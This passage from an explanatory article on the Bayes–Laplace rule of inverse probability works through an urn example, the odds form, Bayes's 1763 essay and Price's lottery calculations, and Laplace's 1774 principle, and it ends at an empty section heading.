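# The general form of the Bayes–Laplace rule of inverse probability

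## What the rule says and how it follows from conditional probability

The Bayes–Laplace rule of inverse probability is a formula for calculating the probabilities of rival hypotheses after an observation. For each hypothesis, it uses the probability of the hypothesis before the observation and the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. To find a hypothesis's new probability, one multiplies these two numbers and divides the product by the sum of the products for all the hypotheses. Physicians use the rule to interpret diagnostic tests, statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities, and some philosophers of science treat it as the core of an account of how evidence bears on theories.

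Most textbooks call the rule Bayes' theorem. Thomas Bayes, an English minister, solved one case of it in an essay published in 1763, after his death. But Fienberg (2006) points out in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?* that Bayes never wrote down the formula for a list of hypotheses. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did so in 1774, when he put forward a rule for any number of causes.

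Three urns contain white and black balls. A quarter of the balls in urn 1 are white, half in urn 2, and three quarters in urn 3. An experimenter rolls a die and chooses urn 1 on a 1, 2 or 3, urn 2 on a 4 or 5, and urn 3 on a 6. She draws one ball from that urn and shows an onlooker that it is white. The onlooker knows the procedure and the contents of the urns but has not seen the die. What probability should he give to the ball having come from each urn?

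### Conditional probability and the vocabulary

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of B:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

The probability of A given B is, in effect, the share of cases of B that are also cases of A. It can differ greatly from the probability of B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives American figures for the year 2000. About 16.6 million Americans were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of them died that year, out of about 2.4 million deaths in all. The probability of dying, given that a person was 75 or older, was therefore 1.36/16.6, or about 8%. The probability of being 75 or older, given that a person died, was 1.36/2.4, or about 57%. The two fractions differ only in their denominators. The Bayes–Laplace rule converts one such probability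 into the other.

The urn problem has three hypotheses, one for each urn. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before anyone takes the observation into account, and here the die fixes the priors at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. For a white ball, the likelihoods are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The onlooker wants the posterior probability of each hypothesis, which is its probability given the white ball.

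"Likelihood" is an awkward word for this, since in everyday English it means the same as "probability". The statistician R. A. Fisher gave it a technical meaning in 1921 to keep the two ideas apart, as Edwards (1997) recounts in *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?*. In the example, the priors add up to 1, and so will the posteriors, but the likelihoods add up to 3/2. Likelihoods don't have to add up to any particular number, because each belongs to a different supposition about where the ball came from.

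The hypotheses must also be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them is true. If two could be true together, adding up the ways of getting a white ball would count some of those ways twice, and if all could be false, the sum would leave some out. The three urns meet this condition because the ball came from exactly one of them.

### The derivation

In 1933, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out what are now the standard axioms of probability. *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (Kolmogorov, 1950), the English edition of that work, derives the rule from the axioms in only about two pages. The argument has three steps, in which H is a hypothesis and E is the observation.

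The first step is to multiply out the definition of conditional probability, which one can do in either order:

P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E|H) = P(E) × P(H|E).

For urn 1, the middle expression is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. This is the probability, before the die rolls, that the experimenter will go to urn 1 and draw a white ball. The corresponding products for urns 2 and 3 are 1/6 and 1/8.

Next comes P(E), the overall probability of a white ball. Since a white ball must come from exactly one of the urns, the three ways of getting one do not overlap, and their probabilities add:

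P(E) = P(H₁)P(E|H₁) + P(H₂)P(E|H₂) + … + P(Hₙ)P(E|Hₙ).

Kolmogorov calls this the theorem on total probability. In the example it gives 1/8 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 5/12.

The last step is to divide. Taking the two right-hand expressions of the product rule, dividing both by P(E) and putting the sum in place of P(E) gives the general form:

P(Hᵢ|E) = P(Hᵢ)P(E|Hᵢ) / [P(H₁)P(E|H₁) + … + P(Hₙ)P(E|Hₙ)].

| Urn | Prior | Likelihood of white | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
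|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/10 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 3/10 |
| Total | 1 | | 5/12 | 1 |

Counting gives the same answer. In 24 runs that match the probabilities exactly, the experimenter goes to urn 1 twelve times and draws 3 white balls, to urn 2 eight times and draws 4 white balls, and to urn 3 four times and draws 3 white balls. That makes 10 white balls in all, so the probabilities that a white ball came from urns 1, 2 and 3 are 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10.

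Urn 2 is now the most probable, although it had neither the highest prior nor the highest likelihood. Urn 1 had the highest prior but seldom yields a white ball, while urn 3 often yields one but had a low prior. A hypothesis becomes more probable if its likelihood is greater than P(E), the average of all the likelihoods weighted by the priors, and less probable if its likelihood is smaller. Urn 1 has a likelihood of 1/4, below the average of 5/12, so its probability is multiplied by 3/5. Urns 2 and 3 have likelihoods above the average, so their probabilities are multiplied by 6/5 and 9/5. The probability of an urn with no white balls would fall to zero, however high its prior.

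The rule also works in stages. Suppose the experimenter puts the ball back, draws again from the same urn, and gets another white ball. The onlooker can take 3/10, 2/5 and 3/10 as new priors and apply the rule again, which gives 3/20, 8/20 and 9/20, so urn 3 is now slightly more probable than urn 2. He would get the same result if he started from the original priors and treated the two white balls as one observation, with likelihoods 1/16, 1/4 and 9/16. The likelihoods multiply because, for a given urn, the first draw does not affect the second.

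### Two hypotheses, and the odds form

Often the question is only whether some hypothesis H is true or false. The list then has two members, H and not-H, and the sum has two terms:

P(H|E) = P(H)P(E|H) / [P(H)P(E|H) + P(not-H)P(E|not-H)].

Most people meet this version first, usually in an example about a medical test. H is the hypothesis that the patient has the disease, the prior is the share of the population that has it, and the two likelihoods are the rates at which sick and healthy people test positive.

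The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. If one writes out the rule for H and for not-H and divides the first by the second, P(E) cancels, and what remains is the odds form:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)].

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. The same cancellation works for any two hypotheses on a longer list. Urn 2 began at two thirds the probability of urn 1 and makes a white ball twice as probable, so it ends at 4/3 the probability of urn 1. This comparison doesn't depend on urn 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats these ratios as the most basic form of the rule because P(E) is usually hard to assess in scientific problems and the ratios don't require it. The ratios also determine the posteriors. Urns 2 and 3 end at 4/3 and 1 times the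 probability of urn 1, so the odds against urn 1 are 7/3 to 1, and its probability is 3/10.

### What changes with more than two hypotheses

The two-hypothesis form can compare any hypothesis with its denial, but it does not replace the general form, because the likelihood of a denial that covers several hypotheses depends on their priors and likelihoods. For urn 1 the prior odds are even, and the likelihood is 1/4. If the ball did not come from urn 1, it came from urn 2 or urn 3, and the priors make urn 2 twice as probable as urn 3. The likelihood of "not urn 1" is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 7/12. The posterior odds are then 1/4 to 7/12, or 3 to 7, which agrees with the posterior probability of 3/10.

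The likelihood of "not urn 1", 7/12, depends on which rolls lead to urns 2 and 3 as well as on what those urns contain. If the experimenter had gone to urn 2 on a 6 and to urn 3 on a 4 or 5, urn 1 would have the same prior and the same likelihood, but the likelihood of "not urn 1" would rise to 2/3, and the posterior of urn 1 would fall to 3/11.

Even the direction of the change can depend on the other priors. With the original die rule, the white ball raised the probability of urn 2 from 1/3 to 2/5. If we exchange the priors of urns 1 and 3, so that urn 1 has 1/6 and urn 3 has 1/2, urn 2 keeps its prior of 1/3 and its likelihood of 1/2, but the same white ball lowers its probability to 2/7. This happens because the average likelihood of the other two urns, weighted by their priors, was below that of urn 2 before the exchange and is above it afterward. Two people can therefore agree on the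 contents of every urn and on the prior of urn 2, but disagree about whether a white ball is evidence for urn 2 or against it.

A longer list also raises the question of whether it is complete. If there might be a fourth urn with unknown contents, the posteriors of the known urns are still in the ratio 3 : 4 : 3, but their calculated values no longer hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inductive logic explains that posteriors calculated from a partial list are only upper bounds. Adding the hypothesis "none of these" would complete the list, but that hypothesis needs a likelihood, and when the alternatives are scientific theories there is almost never a way to calculate it.

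### "Inverse", "a posteriori" and "inductive"

A direct probability is the probability of an observation given a hypothesis. For example, the probability of drawing a white ball from urn 3 is 3/4. An inverse probability is the probability of a hypothesis given an observation, such as the probability that a white ball came from urn 3. It goes, in Fienberg's phrase, "from effects to causes". The name came later than the rule. Richard Price, who submitted Bayes's essay for publication, wrote of "the converse problem", and Laplace seems never to have used the term "inverse probability". The earliest use that Edwards knows of is a chapter title in an 1838 book by the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayes' theorem, however, reverses the meanings of "direct" and "inverse", so that the likelihood is the inverse probability.

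"A posteriori" is the older form of "posterior" and means only "after the observation". The term "a priori" can be confusing because philosophers also use it for what one can know without any experience, whereas a prior probability can be based on experience. A doctor's prior for a disease may come from records of how common it is. In the urn problem, 3/10, 2/5 and 3/10 are the posterior probabilities after the first white ball and the prior probabilities for the second.

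The word "inductive" refers to reasoning from observed facts to the laws or conditions behind them. The English logician and economist Jevons, in *The Principles of Science* (1874), held that induction is deduction in reverse, and that the inverse use of probability is induction in numerical form. He added that the calculation is still deductive, as the derivation above shows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* uses "inductive probability" in a related sense, to mean probability relative to the available evidence, as opposed to physical probability. Its example is a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. The inductive probability of heads is 1/2, while the physical probability is either 0 or 1.

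That contrast is part of a long argument over what probabilities are. The 3/10 for urn 1 can be read as a frequency, meaning the share of white balls that would come from urn 1 in a long run of repetitions. It can also be read as a person's degree of belief, or as a logical relation, meaning the degree to which the evidence supports the hypothesis regardless of what anyone believes. The derivation is valid under all three readings, provided the probabilities obey the axioms.

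### The theorem and its use

Nobody disputes the theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability and the addition rule for exclusive cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on it calls it "a mathematical triviality". There is also little to dispute when the problem gives the priors. In a factory example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% are faulty. A faulty item has probability 0.2 of coming from the first machine, 0.2 from the second and 0.6 from the third, and a manager could check this by counting the faulty items from each machine.

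The rule needs priors, and sometimes none are given. Without the die, the onlooker would know only that the experimenter chose one of the three urns somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the axioms as "silent regarding the initial assignment of probabilities", apart from the extreme cases of 0 and 1. He might give each urn a prior of 1/3, on the principle that possibilities are equally probable when one has no reason to choose between them. The priors then cancel out of the formula, and the posteriors after a single white ball are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which makes urn 3 the most probable. The calculation with the die is also correct, and it gave 3/10, 2/5 and 3/10 only because it started from different priors.

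Jevons gives this equal-priors version of the rule, with no priors in the formula. The only general proof he had seen was by the French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, who represents each cause by a ballot box. If three boxes of ten balls hold 7, 4 and 3 white ones, and a white ball is drawn after all the balls are mixed together, the probability that it came from the first box is 7/14. But because the boxes hold equal numbers of balls, the drawn ball is equally likely to have come from any of them before its colour is known, so the proof relies on an unstated assumption of equal priors.

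Nineteenth-century critics, including the logicians George Boole and John Venn, objected to assigning equal priors out of ignorance. Fisher made a similar complaint in 1932. In a passage Edwards quotes, he wrote that mathematicians had been tempted to apply the procedure where prior knowledge is "certainly not of the definite kind postulated".

How much the objection matters depends on the likelihoods. Jevons cites the discovery of iron in the sun, where the chemist Robert Bunsen and the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff matched at least sixty bright lines in the spectrum of iron with dark lines in sunlight. Jevons put the probability of each match arising by accident at one half, and so the probability of sixty at less than one in a million million million. If iron in the sun would make the matches nearly certain, prior odds of a billion to one against iron would become odds of about a billion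 to one in its favor. The calculation assumes that accidental matches would be independent and that iron and accident are the only two explanations, but no reasonable dispute over the prior could reverse the result. With one white ball and three urns, the likelihoods differ by a factor of three at most, so the choice of priors decides which urn is most probable.

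## Bayes's table: an unknown chance inferred from successes and failures

In the urn problem, a die supplied the priors. In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes took up a harder case, in which a person knows only how many times an event has happened and how many times it has failed. He asks for the chance that the event's probability in a single trial lies between any two given values. For example, if a machine has turned out ten good parts and one bad one, what is the chance that its probability of making a good part is between 0.90 and 0.92? The hypotheses are now all the possible values of the unknown probability from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many.

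Bayes died in April 1761. His friend Richard Price, a minister and moral philosopher, found the essay among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society, which heard it on 23 December 1763. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, credits Price with about half of the published text, including an introductory letter and an appendix that contains all the numerical examples. In the letter, Price explains that Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham de Moivre had answered the direct question of how close the proportion of successes will come to a known probability in a long series of trials. But Price knew of nobody who had solved the converse problem, and he thought that any clear account of inductive reasoning needed the solution.

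Price also ordered separate copies with a bolder title, which described the essay as a way to calculate "the Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction". Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, infers from this title that Price almost surely wanted to use the essay against the philosopher David Hume in a dispute over theology, and that Bayes may have wanted to as well. Bayes's essay never mentions Hume, but Price used the appendix's figures against Hume's essay on miracles in a 1767 book, so the evidence is much better for Price than for Bayes.

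### Probability as the value of a ticket

Bayes defines probability through money. An "expectation", in the language of his time, was a claim to some sum if a given event happened, much like a lottery ticket. The probability of the event is the value of the ticket divided by the sum it pays. If a ticket that pays £24 if it rains tomorrow is worth £6, the probability of rain is 1/4. According to Price, Bayes apologized for this peculiar definition and adopted it to avoid disputes about the word "probability", which people used in different senses. But people could agree that a ticket is worth more when the event is more likely.

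The ticket's value here is what a person ought to reckon it is worth, whatever people would really pay. Many later Bayesians took a probability to be one person's degree of belief. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid finds that interpretation "at best only implicit" in Bayes's essay.

Two rules follow from the definition. Proposition 1 is that the values of tickets on mutually exclusive events add up. Proposition 2 is that the odds on an event equal the ratio between what the holder loses if the event fails and what he gains if it happens. The holder of the rain ticket loses £6 if it doesn't rain and gains £18 if it does, so the odds on rain are 6 to 18, or 1 to 3.

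Proposition 3 concerns two events, one after the other. Its proof follows the value of a ticket as the first event turns out one way or the other. Take the three urns again, and a ticket that pays £24 if the die sends the experimenter to urn 1 and she then draws a white ball. Call its value V. If the die sends her to urn 1, where a quarter of the balls are white, the ticket becomes worth £6 and the holder has gained 6 − V. If the die sends her elsewhere, he has lost V. The odds on urn 1 are even, so by Proposition 2 the gain equals the loss, and V is £3. The probability of both events is therefore 3/24, or 1/8, which is the probability of urn 1 times the probability of a white ball from it. The same steps with letters in place of pounds give the general rule:

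P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), where A happens before B.

Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, points out that De Moivre had already given a betting argument for this rule. Dividing by P(A) gives the formula for conditional probability as a corollary. Raman (2008), in *Notes on Bayes' Essay*, remarks that Bayes was trying to prove this formula, which modern theory takes as a definition.

A modern reader would get the inverse case by swapping A and B, but Bayes could not, because his proof depends on the order of events. The ticket changes value when the die lands, before anyone draws a ball. The onlooker in the urn problem sees the ball first and still does not know what the die showed, so Proposition 3 does not cover his situation.

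### When the second event is known first

Bayes tries to cover it in Propositions 4 and 5. Suppose the experimenter repeats the whole procedure every day. The onlooker holds a ticket that pays £24 if the first white ball comes from urn 1. If a day's ball is black, the ticket carries over to the next day.

This ticket has some value v. On any day the probability of a white ball from urn 1 is 3/24, which contributes £3 to v. The probability of a black ball is 14/24, and in that case the onlooker still has a ticket worth v. So v = 3 + (14/24)v, which gives v = £7.20. The probability that the ticket will pay is 7.20/24, or 3/10. Proposition 4 is the general result that this probability equals P(A and B)/P(B).

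In the corollary to Proposition 4, Bayes supposes that the onlooker learns that today's ball is white, but not which urn it came from. The ticket will now pay or lapse on today's ball. If its value had fallen, the onlooker could reasonably pay something to exchange it for a fresh ticket. He would then have to do the same at every white ball, and would never let a ticket reach its result. Bayes calls this "evidently absurd". If the value had risen, it would be reasonable to refuse money offered for making the exchange, again and again, which Bayes finds equally absurd. The value must therefore still be £7.20. But the ticket now pays if and only if today's white ball came from urn 1, so the probability of urn 1 given the white ball is 3/10.

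Proposition 5 states the result. If someone discovers that the second of two events has happened, and guesses from this that the first has happened too, the probability that he is right is the probability of both divided by the probability of the second. In modern notation,

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where A happens before B but the observer learns B first.

The proposition lacks several parts of the general form. It has no list of hypotheses, it gives the probability of both events as a single number without splitting it into prior and likelihood, and it provides no way to find P(B). Bayes had the propositions needed to supply these parts, but he combined them only for the table. Proposition 3 gives the product for each hypothesis, Proposition 1 allows the products to be added, and Proposition 5 gives the division.

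Readers have had trouble with the proof. Todhunter, in *A History of the Mathematical Theory of Probability* (1865), called this part of the essay "excessively obscure" and preferred a footnote by Price, who applied the product rule to the two events in the reverse order. The footnote is easier to follow because it assumes what Bayes was trying to prove, that the order makes no difference. Shafer, in *Bayes's Two Arguments for The Rule of Conditioning* (1982), concluded that the argument for Proposition 3 can be made rigorous if one draws the events as a branching tree that unfolds step by step, but that the argument for Proposition 5 "does not stand up to scrutiny".

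### Called-off bets

Part of Bayes's idea reappears in a 1937 argument by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who based conditional probability on bets that are called off if a condition fails. A called-off bet on urn 1 given white pays £24 if the ball is white and came from urn 1, pays nothing if it is white and came from another urn, and returns the price if it is black. Bayes's daily ticket is very similar, except that after a black ball the holder gets a fresh ticket instead of his money back.

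Suppose the onlooker agrees that a white ball has probability 10/24 and a white ball from urn 1 has probability 3/24, but values the called-off ticket at £12, as if the probability of urn 1 given white were 1/2. An opponent can then offer him three trades, each at a price he considers fair. The table shows his gain or loss in pounds.

| Onlooker's trade | White, urn 1 | White, urn 2 or 3 | Black |
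|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the called-off ticket for £12 | +12 | −12 | 0 |
| Sells for £3 a ticket paying £24 on "white and urn 1" | −21 | +3 | +3 |
| Buys for £5 a ticket paying £12 on "white" | +7 | +7 | −5 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

He loses £2 whatever happens. If he had valued the called-off ticket below £7.20, the opponent could have reversed the trades and made a sure profit. Only a value of £7.20 avoids a sure loss. This is 3/10 of £24, and 3/10 is the probability of "white and urn 1" divided by the probability of "white".

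The argument is sound, but all three prices apply before anyone draws a ball. It shows how much a called-off bet should cost in advance, not what the onlooker should pay for a plain bet on urn 1 once he has heard that the ball is white. Bayes's corollary was meant to establish that second price, but it works only on an assumption about how the news reaches him. Suppose an assistant reports every white ball from urn 3 but only half of those from urns 1 and 2. In 48 typical runs the experimenter draws 6, 8 and 6 white balls from the three urns, and the assistant reports 3, 4 and 6 of them. When the onlooker hears "white", the probability of urn 1 is 3/13 and his ticket is worth about £5.54, less than if the assistant reported every white ball, even though the report is true. It would then be right, not absurd, for him to pay a pound for a fresh ticket each time, since some tickets would still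 be settled by white balls that the assistant did not report.

Shafer concludes that arguments of this kind, from de Moivre's to de Finetti's, justify changing a probability after learning B only when a protocol fixed beforehand made B one of the things a person might learn at that point. Protocols allow far fewer changes than the formula seems to. Three yes-or-no observations define 256 events, but if they are made in a set order, a person can be in only seven different situations before the last observation, counting the start. Shafer adds that people often cannot lay down a protocol for everything they might learn.

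The objection has little effect on Bayes's own problem. The number of throws on the table is fixed, and the observer is told the number of successes and failures whatever they turn out to be. The ratio in Proposition 5 is therefore the right one to use, even if Bayes's proof of it fails.

### The table

The table is square, and so level that a ball thrown onto it is equally likely to stop on any two parts of equal area. Someone throws a first ball and draws a line through the place where it stops, parallel to one side of the table. He then throws a second ball n times. A throw is a success if the ball stops between that side and the line, and a failure otherwise. An observer who cannot see the table is told that there were p successes and q failures, and has to judge where the line is.

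Let x be the distance of the line from the side, as a fraction of the table's width. The first ball gives x a uniform prior, so the probability that x lies in some interval equals the interval's length. Once the line is in place, the probability of success on each throw is x. The hypothesis about the line's position is therefore also a hypothesis about the probability the observer wants to know.

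For a given x, the probability of p successes and q failures in a particular order is x^p(1−x)^q. There are n!/(p!q!) possible orders, a number that we can call C, so the likelihood of x is C·x^p(1−x)^q. Proposition 8 gives the probability, before the first throw, that x will lie between a and b and that p successes and q failures will follow. In modern notation it is

C ∫ₐᵇ x^p(1−x)^q dx.

This can be shown by cutting the interval from a to b into narrow strips. The prior probability that the line falls in a strip is the strip's width. The likelihood is nearly constant within each strip, so Proposition 3 gives width times likelihood as the probability of the line falling there and the throws coming out as they did. The line can fall in only one strip, so by Proposition 1 these probabilities add. Bayes did this with areas under a curve, fitting one set of rectangles just above the curve and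 another just below it. He showed that any answer larger or smaller than the area leads to a contradiction.

If the interval runs from 0 to 1, the same formula gives the total probability of p successes and q failures. Proposition 9 then divides the first quantity by the second, as Proposition 5 allows:

P(a < x < b | p successes, q failures) = ∫ₐᵇ x^p(1−x)^q dx / ∫₀¹ x^p(1−x)^q dx.

This is the general form with an integral in place of the sum. The uniform prior cancels, as equal priors did for the urns, and so does C. After one success and no failures, for instance, the integral of x is 3/8 from 1/2 to 1 and 1/2 from 0 to 1, so the chance that x is greater than 1/2 is 3/4. Price gave this as his first example, as odds of three to one that the event has "somewhat more than an even chance" of happening again. Some nineteenth-century writers thought he had confused this with the probability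 that the next trial will succeed, but Todhunter read the passage closely and concluded that he had not.

### From the table to any unknown event

A machine's unknown probability of success isn't set by throwing a ball, so applying Proposition 9 to it requires a reason to treat that probability as if it were the position of the line. According to Price's letter, Bayes at first simply assumed that an unknown probability is equally likely to lie in any two intervals of the same length. He later worried that not everyone would accept this, so he kept the assumption out of his mathematics and gave his reasons for treating unknown probabilities this way in a separate note, or scholium, after Proposition 9.

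The scholium begins with a fact about the table. Before the first ball is thrown, the probability of exactly p successes in n throws is

C ∫₀¹ x^p(1−x)^q dx = 1/(n+1),

which is the same for every p from 0 to n. Bayes gets it by computing the area, but one can also see it without calculus. Altogether n + 1 balls come to rest on the table, counting the first, and each is equally likely to stop anywhere. The number of successes is the number of later balls that stop nearer to the side than the first one does. The first ball is as likely to be the nearest of them all as the second nearest, or the third, so every number of successes is equally probable.

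Bayes then turns to an event about which we know nothing before the trials. Here, he writes, "I have no reason to think" that one number of successes will occur rather than another. The same is true of the table, so he takes the rule for the table to be the rule for any such event. The encyclopedia article *Bayes, Thomas* calls this an argument by analogy that does not follow from any standard axioms. The article adds that, if the argument is correct, it gives "a basis for the whole of statistical inference".

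A uniform prior makes all numbers of successes equally probable, but Bayes needs the converse, that if all numbers are equally probable then the prior is uniform. For a single value of n, the converse is false. With one trial, a prior that puts all its probability on x = 1/2 also makes success and failure equally probable. A prior that allows only two values of x, about 0.211 and 0.789, with probability 1/2 each, makes every number of successes equally probable whether there are one, two or three trials. Yet after three successes in three trials, it gives no chance that x is above 0.8, while the uniform prior gives a chance of 0.59.

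The two-valued prior does not give equal probabilities at n = 4, where the probabilities of 0 to 4 successes are 7/36, 8/36, 6/36, 8/36 and 7/36. Only the uniform prior gives equal probabilities for every n. The probability that all n trials succeed is the average of x^n under the prior, and this must equal 1/(n + 1) if the n + 1 possible counts are equally probable. The averages for all n determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and these are the averages of the uniform distribution. Bayes speaks only of "a certain number of trials", but the property of the table that he appeals to holds for every number. If his condition is read as covering every number, the step from equally probable counts to the uniform prior is mathematically valid.

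Bayes's premise that every number of successes is equally probable does not follow from ignorance about the event alone. Three trials can turn out in eight ways if order counts, and somebody with no reason to prefer any of them might give each a probability of 1/8. One success would then be three times as probable as none. Extended to any number of trials, this choice amounts to certainty that x is 1/2, which no run of successes could change. Bayes's choice gives three successes in a row a probability of 1/4 and each of the three orders with two successes and a failure only 1/12. It lets a person learn from experience, which is a strong reason to prefer it, but the argument "I have no reason to think otherwise" fits both choices equally well.

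Stigler counts the scholium as an argument for the uniform prior. In his reading, which goes back to a 1982 article, Bayes placed the indifference on something observable, such as the number of successes in ten trials. The chance x is hidden, and one could equally well describe it by its square or by the odds, but a prior that is uniform in x is not uniform in either of those. The count does not depend on which description one picks. This makes the scholium a better argument than the bare assumption Bayes started with, though the case of the eight orders shows that even observable results leave some choice about where to be indifferent. Todhunter accepted a uniform prior for the table, where we know that all positions of the line are equally probable, but complained that people who applied the theorem elsewhere often had "no adequate ground" for supposing the same.

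### Price's lottery

Bayes's part of the essay has no numerical examples, so Price worked some out. In one, a man listens to the drawing of a lottery without knowing its proportion of blanks (losing tickets) to prizes. He guesses that there are between 9 and 11 blanks to each prize, which puts x, the probability of a blank, between 9/10 and 11/12. Price calculated how likely the man is to be right if he has heard ten blanks for every prize.

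| Blanks heard | Prizes heard | Chance of fewer than 9 blanks to a prize | Chance of 9 to 11 blanks to a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.659 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.584 | 0.108 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.527 | 0.1525 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.441 | 0.2506 |

The numbers in the last column are low. Even after 110 draws in exactly the proportion he guessed, the odds are about three to one against him. Price expected this to surprise his readers and took it as a warning against judging such questions without calculation. He also noted that the range is very narrow. After 100 blanks and 10 prizes, the true ratio has a 0.441 chance of being below 9 and a 0.308 chance of being above 11, so each of the three possibilities is more likely false than true.

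For small numbers, one can check these figures by hand using a relation that Stigler quotes from twentieth-century commentators on the essay. The chance that x is below some value equals the probability of at least p + 1 successes in n + 1 trials when each trial succeeds with that value as its probability. This holds because, after p successes, the first ball on the table is the (p + 1)th closest to the side, so the line lies within a given distance of the side exactly when at least p + 1 of the n + 1 balls do. For 10 blanks and 1 prize, the chance that x is below 0.9 is therefore the probability of 11 or 12 successes in 12 trials, or 12 × 0.9¹¹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹² = 0.659, which matches Price's figure. For 20 blanks and 2 prizes, the same calculation gives 0.592, where Price printed 0.584, a small error that does not affect the last column.

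With 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes, the exact calculation was too long for Price, so he used an approximation that Bayes had devised. He also moved the upper limit slightly, making the range 10/11 plus or minus 1/110. He reported that the chance was between 0.7953 and 0.9405, which are both too high. After so many draws, the posterior distribution of x is close to a normal curve with a standard deviation of about 0.0087. The range extends 0.0091, or 1.05 standard deviations, on either side of 10/11, and a normal curve has about 0.706 of its area within that distance. Correcting for the slight skew of the true curve gives about 0.705, well below Price's lower limit.

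Price had written in his letter that he believed there was no material error in the calculations, and that if there was, he alone was answerable. He found this error himself within a year. In *A Demonstration of the Second Rule*, a supplement that the Royal Society heard in December 1764, he traces it to a missing factor of 2 in the quantity m², which should be n³/(2pq) but which he had taken as n³/(pq). This made the range look about 1.41 times as wide as it was, measured in standard deviations. With the correct value, Bayes's approximation puts the chance between 0.6512 and 0.7700. Price's improved version narrows this to between 0.6748 and 0.7057, which just includes the modern figure of 0.705.

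The supplement also contains a shortcut for cases like this one. After 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes, Price finds it nearly an even bet that x is within 1/163 of 10/11, two to one that it is within 1/115, and five to one that it is within 1/81. A statistician would now call 1/115 one standard deviation.

All of these numbers depend on the uniform prior, which a man at a real lottery might have reason to doubt. Suppose he thought blanks were probably less common, and gave x a prior that falls in a straight line from its highest value at x = 0 to zero at x = 1. After 10 blanks and 1 prize, his chance of being right would drop from 0.077 to 0.046. After 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes, with the range Price used for that case, it would drop from 0.705 to 0.700.

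## Laplace's urns: from equally probable causes to unequal ones

Bayes's essay dealt with one unknown chance. In 1774, eleven years after Price published it, Laplace, then 25, stated a rule for any list of possible causes, apparently without knowing of Bayes's work. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls Laplace's memoir arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics before 1800, and the first widely read account of inverse probability.

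### The principle of 1774

According to Laplace's principle, if an event can come from any of n causes, then after the event the probabilities of the causes are proportional to the probabilities that they gave to the event. To find the probability of one cause, one divides its likelihood by the sum of all the likelihoods:

P(Hᵢ|E) = P(E|Hᵢ) / [P(E|H₁) + … + P(E|Hₙ)].

Laplace's first illustration has two urns, A and B, with known numbers of white and black tickets. Someone draws a few tickets from one of them, and Laplace asks which urn it was. Suppose A holds three white tickets and one black, B holds two of each, and someone draws two white tickets and one black in a single handful. The probability of this draw is 3/4 from A and 1/2 from B. Dividing each by their sum, 5/4, as the principle requires, gives a probability of 3/5 that the urn was A and 2/5 that it was B.

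The formula contains no priors. Gill (2021), in *Laplace’s “Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens.” (1774)*, lists equally probable causes among the assumptions behind it. The assumption is easy to miss here because "one of the two urns" suggests an even chance. But if the person tossed two coins and chose A only if both landed heads, A would have a prior of 1/4. The products of prior and likelihood would then be 3/16 for A and 6/16 for B, so the probability of A given the same handful would be 1/3.

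### When unequal causes appear

Laplace was working with unequal weights by 1781, though to calculate a direct probability, that of future games. *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (Laplace) considers two players of unknown skill. The stronger wins each game with probability (1+α)/2 and the weaker with probability (1−α)/2, but nobody knows which is which. The probability that a given player wins the first two games is the average of the two cases, (1+α²)/4, which is more than the 1/4 for equal skill. If α is unknown too, Laplace multiplies the answer for each α by that value's probability and adds up the products. He calls these probabilities the "law of possibility" of α, and they could follow any distribution. The denominator of the general form is a sum of this kind.

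Laplace's statement of the rule for causes took longer to change. His lecture at a Paris teachers' college, printed as *Leçons de mathématiques données à l’École Normale en 1795* (Laplace), still divides the likelihood of one cause by the sum of the likelihoods and doesn't mention causes that are unequally probable beforehand. He must have revised the lecture before it was printed, since the printed text cites Paris records up to the end of 1809.

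Laplace later expanded the lecture into a popular introduction to his theory, first published in 1814. In the English translation, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the passage appears almost word for word as the sixth of ten principles, with an added clause that gives the rule its general form. If the causes are unequally probable beforehand, each likelihood is replaced by "the product of this probability by the possibility of the cause itself".

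The clause also appears, with a proof, in Laplace's main treatise, published in 1812 with further editions in 1814 and 1820. *The Analytic Theory of Probabilities* (Laplace, 2021) translates the 1820 edition. Judging by these texts, the change dates from the few years around 1812, nearly four decades after the memoir. The treatise has only one sentence and one formula on unequal causes before it turns to urns whose possible contents are all equally probable.

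### From principle to theorem

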